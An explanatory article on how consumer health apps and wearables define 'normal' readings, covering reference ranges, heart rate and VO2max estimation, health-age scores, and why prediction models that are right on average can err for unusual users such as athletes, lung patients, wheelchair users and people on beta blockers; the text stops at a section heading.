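# Normal ranges and typical users in consumer health apps: how they are built, whom they misfit and what can be done

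## What does an app mean when it calls a reading normal?

Consumer health apps are programs, mostly on phones, watches and rings, that record information about the body and help users interpret it. They track pulse, breathing, blood oxygen, skin temperature, sleep, menstrual cycles and fitness, and chatbots now answer questions about the same readings. People buy these products without a prescription and interpret the readings without a doctor. *Inter- and intraindividual variability in daily resting heart rate* (Quer, Gouda and colleagues, 2020) reported that about one in five American consumers owned a watch or band that could track their pulse all day.

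Few people know whether 14 breaths a minute is a lot, so an app compares the number with some idea of normal and marks it as in or out of range. Normal usually means what was ordinary in a group of people measured by the app's makers or by scientists whose work they borrow. Some apps use the wearer's own past readings instead, as Apple's Vitals app does after seven nights of wear, though according to Apple World Today's *How to use the Vitals app in watchOS 11* (2024), Apple developed the method for classing a reading as out of range on data from a large study of other wearers. The comparison works tolerably well for people who resemble those measured, but it can falsely worry or reassure people who don't.

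### How a reference range comes about

The method for deciding what is normal came from hospital laboratories. According to *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry* (Timbrell, 2024), before the 1960s each laboratory drew up its own "normal range" from a loosely defined group of patients, and the range applied only to that laboratory's patients and methods. In 1969, the researchers Gräsbeck and Saris proposed at a congress that laboratories choose their comparison group properly. This led to the reference range, the interval that holds the middle 95% of the values measured in a chosen group of healthy people.

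To set a normal range, researchers recruit people without apparent disease, screen them by medical history, examination or laboratory tests, and measure them all by the same method. The range is the middle 95% of the values, leaving out the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The standard guideline calls for at least 120 people. With 120, the range leaves out three values at each end, so a few people determine both limits. If the values form a bell curve, researchers can instead take the average and go two standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) to either side. Many clinical values do not form a bell curve. For these, *The Meaning of Clinical Normality* (Boorse, 2022) describes transforming the numbers first, for instance by taking logarithms, or using the percentiles directly.

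A normal range depends on who counts as "healthy". According to *Interpretating Normal Values and Reference Ranges for Laboratory Tests* (Doles, Mon and colleagues, 2025), laboratories often use blood donors, and many measure nobody and take the range from a textbook or the equipment maker. Donors are generally fit. For free light chains, a group of blood proteins, the donors' range gives an abnormal result in 36% of adults who come to a specialist hospital with no sign of the disorder being tested for. So the 95% figure holds only for people like those in the sample.

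Wearables have produced ranges of the same kind from far more people. Quer and colleagues took nearly 33 million daily resting pulses from 92,457 Fitbit wearers and found that 95% of the men had a pulse between 50 and 80 beats a minute and 95% of the women between 53 and 82. The researchers had no clinical data on these people, so the ranges show what is common among Fitbit wearers and are not, strictly, reference ranges. Yale Medicine's *What is a normal resting heart rate* uses the customary medical range for adults, 60 to 100. A man with a pulse of 55 is therefore below the medical range but within the Fitbit one. Part of the difference is probably because Fitbit estimates a person's pulse on waking, before they get out of bed.

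### One healthy reading in twenty

The procedure trims 5% from a group that researchers picked for its good health, so one in twenty readings from healthy people falls outside the range. No theory supports the figure of 95%. Boorse, following the clinician Alvan Feinstein, calls both the size and the placement of the cut arbitrary, and laboratories sometimes depart from it. For troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, they set a single upper limit at the 99th percentile. Widening a range gives fewer healthy people a false alarm but misses more people whose disease has moved the value only a little. A fixed 95% settles this trade-off the same way for every measurement, however harmful a miss or a false alarm would be.

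The chance of a false alarm also grows with repeated readings. If a healthy person has a 95% chance of landing inside the range on each reading, and the readings are independent (one result carries no information about the next), the chance of at least one "abnormal" result in n readings is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 23% for five readings, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Boorse quotes the physician Edmond Murphy's remark that, by this reasoning, "a normal person is anyone who has not been sufficiently investigated". Murphy thought this conclusion was absurd and a reason to stop calling the range normal. Boorse accepts it because a pathologist can find something minor wrong with nearly everybody, and he objects to the word "normal" for other reasons.

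Apple's Vitals app tracks five overnight measurements on most watch models: heart rate, breathing rate, blood oxygen, wrist temperature and length of sleep. If each range held exactly 95% of a healthy wearer's nights and the five measurements varied independently, at least one would fall outside its range on 23% of nights, or about 83 nights a year. Apple sends a notification only when several are out of range at once, which filters out most of these chance readings. Under the same assumptions, two or more would be out of range together on about 2.3% of nights, or eight a year.

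Real readings are not independent, though, and *Abnormal laboratory results*, an Australian article for doctors, gives this warning with its figure of 64% for twenty blood tests. When measurements move together, outliers cluster on the same days, so fewer days have any, but the long-run share of outlying readings is still one in twenty. On a watch, a cold or an evening's drinking may shift pulse and temperature together. The rule about several measurements is meant to catch such shifts, but because measurements move together, the figure of eight nights is probably too low.

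### Common, healthy, usual

Even a perfectly made range doesn't settle what "normal" means for a reading inside it. Murphy counted seven meanings of the word that matter in medicine, including "fits a bell curve", "often met with", "harmless" and "ideal". Boorse thinks this is far too many. In his account the word always means typical in some way, and when it seems to carry approval, the approval comes from the context. Everyone assumes that typical thyroid levels are good to have, for example, so a report of normal levels is a relief. The philosopher Ian Hacking, whom Boorse criticises, held that the word itself describes both how things are and how they ought to be. The dispute makes little difference to a person looking at a watch, who is relieved by a normal reading on either account.

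Three senses of "normal" cause most of the confusion in health apps. A reading can be common, meaning many people have a similar one. It can be healthy, meaning it goes with a body that works well or with a low risk of disease. Or it can be usual for the person, meaning it is close to their own level on other days.

A reading can be common without being healthy. Doles and colleagues give the average body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) in the United States as about 30, while the range that doctors consider healthy is 18.5 to 25. Experts base that range on who falls ill, because a range covering the middle 95% of the present population would count much obesity as normal. The third sense of normal, what is usual for one person, is narrower than either. In the Fitbit data, people's average pulse ranged from 40 to 109 beats per minute, with a standard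 deviation between people of 7.7, but one person's pulse varied from day to day with a standard deviation of only about 3. Personal ranges for blood counts are also narrower, about a third as wide as those of the population, according to American Scientist's *Redefining Normal* (2025).

Makers have a regulatory reason not to say outright that "normal" means healthy. *General Wellness* (2026), guidance on low-risk products from the FDA, the American regulator of drugs and medical devices, allows wellness apps to display ranges, trends and baselines, and to suggest that a professional's opinion may be helpful when a reading falls outside the range. The notification may not describe the reading as abnormal, pathological or diagnostic, which is why apps use words like "typical". Apple's support page says that Vitals measurements are not for medical use, yet it describes overnight vitals in one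 screenshot as "within a favorable range" and daytime vitals in another as "within a typical range". Favorable and typical mean different things, but a wearer could understandably confuse them.

### A runner at 42

If a wearable shows a resting pulse of 42 for a trained runner with no symptoms, the reading is probably accurate. *Validation of nocturnal resting heart rate and heart rate variability* (Dial, Hollander and colleagues, 2025) compared wearables with an electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity, in 13 healthy adults over 536 nights. Two generations of the Oura ring were off by less than 2% on average, which at this pulse is less than one beat per minute.

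Whether a resting pulse of 42 is common depends on the comparison group. It is below the range for both men and women in the Fitbit data, but up to 80% of high-level athletes have a slow pulse, according to *Abnormal electrocardiogram findings in athletes* (Finocchiaro, Zorzi and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement by European heart specialists. The statement also suggests that 42 is healthy for this runner, since a resting pulse above 30 may be normal in an athlete who trains hard and has no symptoms, and needs no further tests unless the heart responds abnormally to exercise. Because 42 is usual for this runner, a rise to 65 would matter more, but no population range would flag it, since 65 is the average among the Fitbit wearers.

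Apple's default alerts go off when the pulse is above 120 or below 40 while the wearer seems to have been inactive for ten minutes, though users can change these limits. A runner with a pulse of 42 therefore gets no alert by default. But the runner's pulse may well drop below 40 during sleep, so a harmless effect of training can trigger a warning.

A pulse below 60 means something different in people who do not train, and Mayo Clinic's *Heart rate* advises them to talk to a professional if theirs is often that low. But a slow pulse can persist long after training stops. Finocchiaro and colleagues cite a study of 157 former elite athletes who had stopped training more than five years before, in which 65% still had a slow pulse and 18% were still under 50. An app that considered only their current exercise would classify them as sedentary people with an unexplained slow pulse. Conversely, a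 very slow pulse in an athlete can accompany severe under-eating, in which case it is usual for that person but not healthy.

### A lung patient at 90%

In someone with a long-standing illness, a reading can be normal for that person but below the healthy range. *Pulse oximetry*, by the British charity Asthma + Lung UK, gives a healthy blood oxygen level as around 95 to 100% and says a level under 92% should lead to a referral. *Pulse Oximetry*, a leaflet from St Helens Hospital in north-west England for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways), gives a range of 88 to 92%. It asks them to ring the COPD team if their level drops from what is normal for them or goes below 88%.

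Such a patient's reading of 90% is uncommon in the population and fairly ordinary among people with the same disease, but it is not healthy. An app with a fixed floor of 95% would flag it every day until the patient stopped looking. An app that had learned only the patient's own past would correctly show it as typical, which a hopeful reader could mistake for good news. The useful signal is a fall from 90% to 87%, but it might not stand out in either app, because a fixed floor treats both values alike and a personal range catches the fall only if it is narrow enough.

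Health authorities also mix different senses of "normal". The Minnesota Department of Health says that a normal oxygen level is 95% or higher, and that a reading near 90% can be normal for some people with sleep apnea or chronic lung disease. But it advises anyone with a home reading under 95% to call their health care provider, which includes the people for whom 90% is normal.

Limits like the hospital's 88% are what Boorse calls clinical decision limits, thresholds that doctors choose by weighing the consequences of acting or not acting. A reference range describes a group and is not a recommendation about what to do. If an app colours both kinds of limit the same red, the user can't tell which kind a reading has crossed.

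### Words for a model's errors

Most apps use a model trained on data, rather than only looking a number up in a table. Such a model is a formula whose settings a computer adjusts until its outputs match a large set of examples with known answers as closely as possible. The examples might be light signals from a wrist, each paired with the pulse from an electrocardiogram at the same moment. The app then applies the formula, with its settings fixed, to people who were not among the examples. The typical user here is someone whose body and habits are near the middle of those examples.

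A model is well calibrated when its predictions match what turns out to be true. If an app gives 1,000 people a 10% risk of some condition and 100 of them prove to have it, the app is well calibrated for the thousand. It can still be poorly calibrated for a subgroup, meaning a set of people who share a stated characteristic, such as an age band, a sex, a body size or a skin tone. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 have a chronic illness, and 20 of those 50 turn out to have the condition. Their risk was 40%, four times what the app showed them. The other 950 had a risk of a little over 8%, so the total still matches the prediction.

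Mean bias is a device's average error against a trusted method, with the sign kept, so readings that are too high cancel readings that are too low. A watch that reads four beats per minute too high for half its users and four too low for the other half has a mean bias of zero, though it is wrong for everyone. Manufacturers and researchers often report mean bias, and a small one is good, but by itself it doesn't show how far off the device may be for any one user.

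### Who is outside the norm

People differ greatly from the typical user for various reasons, and one person may have several. Some have an unusual body, such as a very heavy or very small one. Others have an unusual physiology, like the runner or a woman with irregular cycles. Others, like the lung patient, have a chronic condition that has permanently shifted the usual level of a reading.

Still others belong to a group that the data left out, and there may be nothing unusual about them. Quer and colleagues, for sound data-quality reasons, dropped Fitbit users who had not reported their sex or whose recorded body mass index was under 15 or over 50, and they warn that people who own such devices do not represent the country. Timbrell gives an example from laboratory testing, where most ranges for vitamin B12 come from white populations, although Black people tend to have higher levels than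 other groups. A Black patient's level can therefore be low enough to do harm and still fall within the printed range, and Timbrell thinks doctors have probably missed deficiencies for this reason.

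## Where do population figures enter a consumer health product?

Other people's measurements enter a health product in five places: the range shown on the screen, the algorithm that turns a sensor signal into a reading, the formula that estimates something the device can't measure, the threshold that triggers an alert, and the goal an app suggests by default. Apple's cardio fitness feature has all of these except the goal, and Apple has published more about it than most makers do about theirs, so it is a good example to examine.

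### From light to a reading

Most watches and rings measure the pulse by shining light into the skin and recording what returns, a method called photoplethysmography (PPG). The returning light varies with the amount of blood under the sensor, and an algorithm calculates the pulse rate from the resulting wave. As Jamieson, Chico and colleagues (2025) explain in *A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health*, makers also derive breathing rate, blood oxygen and heart rate variability (how much the time between beats varies) from this signal. Most of the algorithms are secret, so outsiders can't check whose bodies the makers tuned them on.

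Cardio fitness, Apple's name for VO2max, is a partial exception. VO2max is the most oxygen a person can use per minute per kilogram of body weight. Laboratories measure it by analysing a person's breath through a mask while they run or pedal harder and harder. The watch estimates it from how fast the heart beats at a given pace. To relate heart rate to VO2max, Apple (2021) recruited volunteers who took laboratory exercise tests and also wore the watch in daily life, for more than a year on average. Apple used data from 534 of them to design the algorithm and held back data from 221 to check it.

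The design group was 64% men, with an average age of 53. About 18% were obese, ten people had heart failure, four had COPD and one was underweight. Apple acknowledges that the group's racial and ethnic mix did not match that of the United States, but points out that its pulse readings are accurate across skin tones. Pulse is only one input, however, and accurate readings don't guarantee that estimating fitness from pulse works equally well in every group.

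Newer features work the same way. In September 2026, Apple introduced a readiness score from 0 to 10 that rates how much exertion the wearer's body can take that day (Apple, 2026). The score uses the wearer's own activity, vitals and sleep, but Apple developed the scoring on data from volunteers in its Heart and Movement Study.

### A maximum that nobody measured

To express effort as a percentage, an app needs the wearer's maximum heart rate, the fastest pulse they can reach. Measuring it requires a run or ride to exhaustion, so products usually estimate it from age, much as a cycle tracker uses an average cycle length for a new user.

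The best-known formula for maximum heart rate is 220 minus age. According to *Graded Exercise Testing Protocols for the Determination of VO2max*, Fox and colleagues got it by drawing an arbitrary line near the results of ten studies, and they wrote that no single line would represent the data adequately. Robergs and Landwehr later applied proper statistics to a reconstruction of the same data and got 215.4 − 0.9147 × age, with an error of 21 beats per minute either way. Tanaka and colleagues pooled 351 studies of 18,712 healthy people and got 208 − 0.7 × age. Their formula and the old one both give 180 at age 40, but at 70 theirs gives 159 and the old one gives 150.

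Suppose an app shows two 40-year-olds the same target pulse of 144 and labels it as 80% of their maximum, estimated at 180. If one has a true maximum of 200, the target is only 72% of it, and the session is easier than planned. If the other has a true maximum of 160, the target is 90% of it, and the session is much harder than planned.

*Target Heart Rate Formulas for Exercise Stress Testing* puts the standard error of the Tanaka formula for maximum heart rate at about 11.4 beats a minute. If the errors follow a bell curve, about a third of 40-year-olds have a true maximum more than 11 beats away from the formula's estimate of 180, and about 8% are at least 20 beats away, half above and half below.

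A better age-based formula probably won't make estimates of maximal heart rate much more accurate. *Exploratory analysis of the accuracy of age-based maximal heart rate equations* (Martin, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) tested seven formulas on 230 adults who had run to exhaustion on a treadmill. The average errors were small, between 3 beats per minute too low and 6 too high. But the limits of agreement, which contain about 95% of individual errors, were 18 to 24 beats on either side of the average error. Age explained only about 42% of the variation in people's maximums, and fitness had little effect on the errors. Three-quarters of the participants were men and most were recreational athletes, so the spread of errors in the general public may differ.

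The guess about maximum heart rate also enters the fitness estimate. An exercise test that stops short of exhaustion gives several pairs of pulse and oxygen use, and the tester extends a line through them up to the predicted maximum heart rate. Take a 40-year-old who uses 20 mL of oxygen per kilogram per minute at a pulse of 120, and 32 mL at a pulse of 150. The line rises by 0.4 mL per beat and reaches 44 mL at the predicted maximum of 180. If the person's true maximum is 200, their VO2max is 52, and if their true maximum is 160, their VO2max is 36.

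Apple obtained the reference values for its study in this way, using a maximum predicted from age. A watch could therefore agree closely with the reference and still be well off for someone with an unusual maximum, because both would contain the same error.

### The four classes and where they come from

Once the watch has an estimate, the app places it in one of four classes (high, above average, below average or low) relative to people of the same sex and age group (Apple, 2020). The classes start at age 20, and the comparison data come from the Fitness Registry and the Importance of Exercise National Database (FRIEND).

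Ball State University in Indiana set up FRIEND in 2014 to collect exercise tests from laboratories. It holds more than 126,000 tests from around the world, according to *Obesity and Ventilatory Responses During Exercise*. The American standards use a smaller set. In *Updated Reference Standards for Cardiorespiratory Fitness Measured with Cardiopulmonary Exercise Testing*, Kaminsky, Arena and colleagues (2022) analysed 22,379 tests of apparently healthy adults aged 20 to 89, carried out by 34 American laboratories between 1968 and 2021. They calculated the share of people below a given fitness level for each sex and decade of age.

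People who take a maximal exercise test are not a random sample of the public. Most of the people tested in Martin and colleagues' laboratory wanted numbers to guide their training. If many FRIEND laboratories drew similar people, the standards would be too high for everyone else, and there is some evidence for this. Kaminsky and colleagues consider their 2022 standards more representative of the population than the 2015 ones, and the treadmill figures in the 2022 standards are 1.5 to 4.6 mL lower. Apple cited the 2015 standards in its 2021 paper, and its current support page gives no edition. A person whose fitness lies between the old and new limits would be classed as low under the 2015 standards but not under the 2022 ones.

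The newer data also have gaps. Kaminsky, Myers and colleagues (2024), in *2023 update*, still wanted data on children and wider coverage of the United States. Peterman, Arena and colleagues (2020), in *Development of Global Reference Standards for Directly Measured Cardiorespiratory Fitness*, found that fitness differed between countries, so an American standard may misclassify people elsewhere.

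Google's version shows how much the label depends on the comparison group. *Learn about your VO2 max* has six levels, from poor to excellent, with separate limits by age band and sex. A VO2max of 36 is average for a man of 45 and very good for a woman of 45. If the man still has 36 when he turns 50, his label changes from average to good. The last band runs from 60 to 120, so the same limits apply to a man of 61 and a man of 85, although average fitness in FRIEND falls by about 4 mL per decade.

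### Wheelchairs and beta blockers

Apple's *Track your cardio fitness levels* lists outdoor walks, runs and hikes as the only workouts from which the watch makes an estimate. The ground should be fairly flat, and the pulse has to rise roughly 30% of the way from resting to maximum. Estimates are limited to between 14 and 65 mL per kilogram per minute (the upper limit was 60 in 2021), so the watch can't report the true figure for a very ill person or an elite endurance athlete. Google uses only outdoor runs, which leaves out everyone who can walk but not run.

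Apple does not support wheelchair push workouts for this feature, so a wheelchair user who pushes ten kilometres every morning gets no estimate, no class and no warning if their fitness falls. The four classes wouldn't suit them anyway, because the FRIEND standards come from tests on treadmills and exercise bikes, which people work with their legs. People who walk with effort, for instance because of multiple sclerosis or cerebral palsy, may get an estimate, but Apple warns that it can be inaccurate. It is probably too low, because their hearts work harder at any given pace than the algorithm allows for.

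Apple has announced a VO2max test that people can do at home with an iPhone camera and a heart rate sensor. It is part of a redesigned Health app. According to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Apple Health App Redesign* (2026), Apple was still testing the app in the autumn and plans to release it in late 2026. The announcement does not mention a seated version of the test.

Drugs that limit the heart rate, such as beta blockers, cause the opposite error, because the algorithm converts a low pulse at a given pace into a high fitness estimate. Among users in Apple's validation group who took such drugs, the estimate was on average 11.8 mL too high until Apple entered the medication in the app's settings, and 1.6 mL too high afterwards. Google's middle levels for men in their forties are each 4.8 mL wide, so an error of 11.8 mL raises a man by at least two levels. A patient with a true VO2max of 16 would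 see about 28, which is far above the lower reporting limit and probably too high to trigger a warning.

The setting is either on or off and ignores the dose. Apple says that people who take the drugs only occasionally, for example propranolol for stage fright, will probably get better estimates with it off. There is no setting for people whose heart fails to speed up because of disease, a problem that Apple says affects 30 to 80% of heart failure patients, depending on the definition. The watch may overestimate their fitness too. Many people on these drugs have heart disease, and treadmill or bike workouts in a rehabilitation class don't count toward their estimates.

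### Where the alert goes off

Users can ask Apple to notify them when their cardio fitness is consistently low. Between the ages of 20 and 59, low means the bottom fifth of FRIEND for their sex and decade of age, so one person in five in the reference group is low by definition, however healthy the group. From age 60, the limit is fixed at 18 mL for men and 15 mL for women. Apple took these limits from research on how fit people need to be to live independently.

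From a user's sixtieth birthday, Apple's low-fitness alert depends on what they can probably still do, rather than on how they compare with their peers. A man of 59 with a VO2max of 22 can get the alert because he is almost certainly in the bottom fifth (Google counts anything under 26.7 as poor for men in their fifties), but at 60 he can't get it with the same fitness. Apple's reasoning for the older group is sound, because rank among frail people is a poor guide to risk. But the limits for men and women are both close to the lowest value that the watch can report. A woman over 60 gets the alert only if her estimate is between 14 and 15, although individual errors in Apple's own validation had a standard deviation of 4.7.

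### Goals

A default goal is a population figure presented as advice. Examples are the target pulse of 144 and a daily step count. Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues at Google (2026) show where such numbers can come from in their account of an experimental coaching system for people who wear Fitbits and similar devices. The system's starting point is 8,000 steps a day, based on a study of who developed diabetes, and steps beyond 9,000 earn no further credit. Its ideal length of sleep is six to nine hours, based on research on heart disease. In the system, the benefit of exercise starts at 115 minutes a week with a raised pulse and levels off at 500.

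The system then adjusts the goal to the user, favoring changes that are small compared with how much that person's habits already vary. The lifestyle coaches who reviewed the plans rated nearly all of them realistic. Still, some plans recommended more walking to people who were already very active but slept too little. The researchers blame this partly on the lack of an upper limit for the step goals.

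### Comparing wearers with themselves

Some products, such as Apple's Vitals app, compare wearers with their own past. Vitals learns a wearer's typical ranges over seven nights. On the newest watches, the Series 12 and Ultra 4, heart rate variability replaces sleep duration among the overnight measurements, and a daytime view shows resting heart rate and heart rate variability. On many watches sold in the United States since January 2024, Vitals does not include blood oxygen.

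Google calculates a personal range for breathing rate, heart rate variability, skin temperature, blood oxygen and resting heart rate. It uses the average of the user's recent readings, from up to 30 days. A skin temperature baseline takes three nights of readings. A longer period makes the range steadier but slower to follow a real change, such as one caused by a new medicine.

Google's help page also gives population figures beside its explanation of the personal range. It lists a resting heart rate of 60 to 100 beats a minute and 12 to 20 breaths a minute as typical, and adds that active people tend to have a lower pulse. The trained runner with a resting pulse of 42 would be inside the personal range but well below the published one. Both ranges are correct, but the user has to work out which one to go by.

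A personal range also depends on other people's data, because the algorithm that produces the readings was developed from it. If the algorithm reads five beats per minute too high for a certain wearer, it will probably do so every night, and the personal range will be five beats too high as well. The wearer can still use that range to notice a change, but not to learn their actual pulse.

### Health age

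A health age converts a comparison with the population into a number of years. According to Lee and colleagues, Garmin's Fitness Age uses population percentiles for VO2max and resting heart rate, Oura estimates the age of the blood vessels from the shape of the pulse wave, and WHOOP adds up the effects of habits on the risk of death. The iPhone app Vitae lists the FRIEND registry among its sources. Apple's version, announced with the redesigned Health app, can use VO2max, resting heart rate, sleep, heart rate variability and blood tests.

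Lee and colleagues publish the full formula for their own score, Coachable Health Age, which makes it possible to see what a "year" is. They start with hazard ratios, which compare how fast a disease occurs in two groups. A ratio of 1.2 means that it occurs 20% faster in the first group than in the second. They assume that the risk of dying rises by about 10% with each year of age, so a habit that goes with a 10% higher risk counts as one extra year. In symbols:

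years added = (1 / 0.1) × sum of (weight × ln hazard ratio)

The weights keep overlapping habits, such as steps and exercise minutes, from counting twice. Without a weight, a doubled risk adds ln 2 / 0.1, or 6.9 years.

The researchers give the example of a 29-year-old who takes 9,000 steps a day, exercises 420 minutes a week, has a resting pulse of 60 and sleeps seven hours. The steps lower the health age by 0.6 years and the exercise lowers it by 2.4, while pulse and sleep have no effect, so the health age is 26. These four measurements can lower a person's health age by at most 3.3 years.

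The formula works less well for unusual users. If a device records no steps for a wheelchair user, the formula adds 4.9 years, however far they push their chair. If a drug lowers someone's resting pulse from 75 to 60, the formula subtracts 0.9 years, though their habits haven't changed.

If VO2max is available, the score compares it with the usual value for the user's age, sex and weight, calculated with a FRIEND formula. For a 40-year-old woman, the usual value is about 31.6 if she weighs 150 pounds (68 kg) and 22.7 if she weighs 220 pounds (100 kg). If both women have a VO2max of 28, the score adds 1.3 years to the lighter woman's age and subtracts 2 years from the heavier woman's. Apple's cardio fitness classes, which use only age and sex, would put them in the same class.

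The evidence doesn't support reading a health age of 45 in a 40-year-old as the risk of a 45-year-old. The formula implies that five extra years mean about a 65% higher risk. Lee and colleagues checked the score against new cases of high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes and cardiovascular disease among 14,663 participants in All of Us, a large American research programme. After adjusting for age, sex and body mass index, they found that each extra year of health age was associated with only a 2% higher risk, or about 10% for five years. When scores were updated every quarter, the increase was 4% a year. The comparison is rough because the formula's 10% a year refers to deaths rather than new disease, but the gap is large. The score slightly improved predictions of who would fall ill, raising the accuracy of the ranking from 0.649 to 0.654 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

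## Why can a model be right on average and wrong for unusual people?

The formulas for maximum heart rate, cardio fitness and health age each apply one rule to everybody, and makers usually judge such a rule by its average result. A rule with a good average result can still make large errors for some users. This can happen because a small group has little effect on the average, errors in opposite directions cancel, weak signals pull estimates toward the middle, or a relation found in one group fails in another. The worked examples use invented numbers, except where they cite a study.

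### A small group in a large average

Suppose an app's average error is 5 units for 95% of its users and 20 units for the other 5%, who share some unusual trait. The average error across all users is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 20 = 5.75 units. The maker can truthfully report an average error below 6, although one user in twenty gets readings that are off by 20 units on average.

The average error can fall even while a small group's error rises. Suppose an update lowers the error from 5 to 4 for 95% of users and raises it from 20 to 30 for the other 5%. The average error falls from 5.75 to 5.3, so developers who looked only at the average would release the update. They would probably not release it if they looked at squared errors, which give large mistakes more weight. The average squared error rises from 43.75 to 60.2, because even before the update the 5% accounted for 46% of it.

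Mean bias can hide even more, because errors of opposite sign cancel. *Validity of Estimating the Maximal Oxygen Consumption by Consumer Wearables* (Molina-Garcia, Notbohm and colleagues, 2022) pooled 14 studies that compared wearables with laboratory tests of VO2max. Devices that estimated VO2max from exercise had a mean bias of practically zero (−0.09 mL per kilogram per minute), but the limits of agreement ran from 9.92 mL too low to 9.74 mL too high. An error of that size would move a man in his forties by about two of Google's fitness levels. The people in these studies were a fairly uniform group of healthy, active adults with an average age of about 25.

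### Errors that cancel

The earlier example of chronically ill users showed that good overall calibration can hide a small group's errors. Checking calibration among people given the same predicted risk can miss them too. Suppose an app shows 1,000 people a risk of 20%. The true risk is 18% for 900 of them and 38% for the other 100, so 162 + 38 = 200 people fall ill, as predicted. The estimate is 2 points too high for the 900, which hardly matters, but it is only about half the true risk for the 100.

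Researchers often sort people by predicted risk and check each level separately, but that doesn't reveal the errors here because all 1,000 users received the same prediction. The errors appear only when researchers split the users by the trait that separates the two groups, so some of them want models to be calibrated for many subgroups at once.

Whether the app could do better depends on what it records. If the 100 are the users over 70 and the app has everyone's age, a better model could show them 38% and everyone else 18%. If nothing in the data separates the two groups, 20% is the best estimate the app can give each user.

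### Shrinkage toward the mean

Some errors grow with a person's distance from the average, even if the person belongs to no particular subgroup. Suppose the average VO2max among an app's users is 35, and the watch's signals explain 70% of the variation between people (strictly, of the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation). The rest comes from things that the watch can't measure. For a calibrated model, people with a given true value then receive, on average, this estimate:

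average estimate = mean + share explained × (true value − mean)

Someone with a true VO2max of 60 mL/kg/min gets an estimate of 35 + 0.7 × 25 = 52.5. Someone at 20 gets 35 + 0.7 × (−15) = 24.5. The estimate is 7.5 too low for the very fit person and 4.5 too high for the unfit one, while for people at 35 it is right on average.

Even a well-calibrated model tends to underestimate very fit people, because they are rare. Signals that point to a very high VO2max come from a few people who are that fit and a larger number who are somewhat less fit but have, say, a naturally slow pulse. The best single estimate for all of them is therefore lower than the signals alone suggest. Among people whose watches show 52.5, the true values average 52.5, as calibration requires, but some have 47 and a few have 60. If true values across the population follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, only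 about one in twenty people with a true VO2max of 60 will see an estimate of 60 or more.

A maker could undo the shrinkage by moving every estimate further from the mean, so that people with a true value of 60 got 60 on average, but this would also magnify the random errors. With the same bell curve, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) would rise from 5.5 to 6.5 mL, and more people of ordinary fitness would get very high or very low estimates. A maker that wants the smallest overall error will therefore accept the shrinkage.

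The 70% is close to what researchers achieve with real data. Spathis, Perez-Pozuelo and colleagues (2022), in *Longitudinal cardio-respiratory fitness prediction through wearables in free-living environments*, used data from 11,059 British adults who had worn sensors in daily life and taken an exercise test. Age, sex and body measurements explained 36% of the variation in VO2max, and adding resting pulse raised this to 61%. The best model, which also used a week of movement and heart rate data, explained 67%. Among men alone or women alone it explained only 59%, presumably because some of the variation it explained overall was the difference between the sexes. At 59%, a woman whose VO2max is 10 mL above the average for women would get an estimate about 6 mL above it. The exercise test stopped short of exhaustion, so some of the unexplained variation is probably error in the test.

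Shrinkage also creates gaps in error between groups, even if the sensor works equally well for everyone. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, proved this for linear models, which predict by adding up weighted inputs. In their example, the true values average 1 in a larger group and 4 in a group half that size, and the measurement adds the same amount of random noise to everybody's value. The best line through the data shrinks differences to 8/11 of their true size. Its predictions average 3.45 for the smaller group, which is 0.55 too low, and 1.27 for the larger group, which is 0.27 too high. The smaller group's error is twice as large because its true average is twice as far from the overall mean of 2.

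Khani and Liang assumed unlimited data, so a shortage of data from the smaller group can't explain the gap in errors between groups. When they added noise to three real datasets, the gap grew in the data on school pupils and on crime rates, where the groups had different averages, but not in the data on law students, where the groups were similar. A model that knows which group each person belongs to can get each group's average right. But it will then give different estimates to two people from different groups who have the same true value and the same measurement.

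### A relation that holds in one group only

Suppose a model learns from people who take no heart medicine that VO2max is 0.5 mL higher for each beat per minute that their pulse is lower at a given pace. A user then starts a drug that lowers their pulse at that pace by 20 beats per minute, and the estimate rises by 10 mL although their fitness hasn't changed. Adding data from another million people who don't take the drug would make the 0.5 figure more precise, but the user's estimate would still be 10 mL too high.

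Recruiting people who take the drug helps little unless the app records who takes it. If they make up 10% of the new data and nothing else distinguishes them, the best correction is to lower everyone's estimate by 1 mL. Estimates are then still 9 mL too high for people on the drug, and 1 mL too low for everyone else. The app needs to ask about the drug, and the answer can improve its estimates more than a lot of extra data would, as Apple's medication setting shows.

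### Which errors more data can cure

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a model's error in each group into three parts to separate errors that more data will reduce from errors that it won't. Variance is the error that comes from learning from one particular sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Bias, in this technical sense, is the error of a model that is too simple for the pattern, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the same inputs, and reducing it requires measuring something new.

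If a model has a large error for a group because few of its members were in the data, the error comes from variance, and recruiting more of them will help. If age would separate two groups but the model is too simple to use it, the error comes from bias, which a more flexible model would remove. The missing information about a drug is noise, and so is whatever causes shrinkage in a well-made model. Noise is hardest to deal with when it differs between groups. Chen and colleagues prove that a model can then give the groups equal errors only if it gets more information or makes the predictions worse for somebody.

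A maker can often find out which problem it has by training the model on more and more of the data it already holds. Chen and colleagues found that a group's error usually falls along a curve of this kind:

error = a × n^(−b) + c

n is the number of people from the group, a and b describe how fast the error falls, and c is the floor that it approaches. Take a = 100, b = 0.5 and c = 8, which are also invented values. The error is 18 with 100 people from the group, 13 with 400 and 9 with 10,000. Adding the first 300 people to the original 100 therefore reduces the error by 5, while adding another 9,600 reduces it by only 4. If the error for the majority has reached a floor of 4, a gap of at least 4 will remain however many people from the group the maker recruits.

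The floor is hard to estimate from a small sample because the curve is still falling. A maker with 50 wheelchair users in its data, for example, may not be able to tell whether it needs more of them or a different sensor. Chen and colleagues suggest finding clusters in which one group has far more errors than another, then asking what new measurement would tell the people in the cluster apart. In their tests on hospital records, the accuracy of death predictions for cancer patients differed by as much as 20% between groups.

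### Shrinkage in real watches

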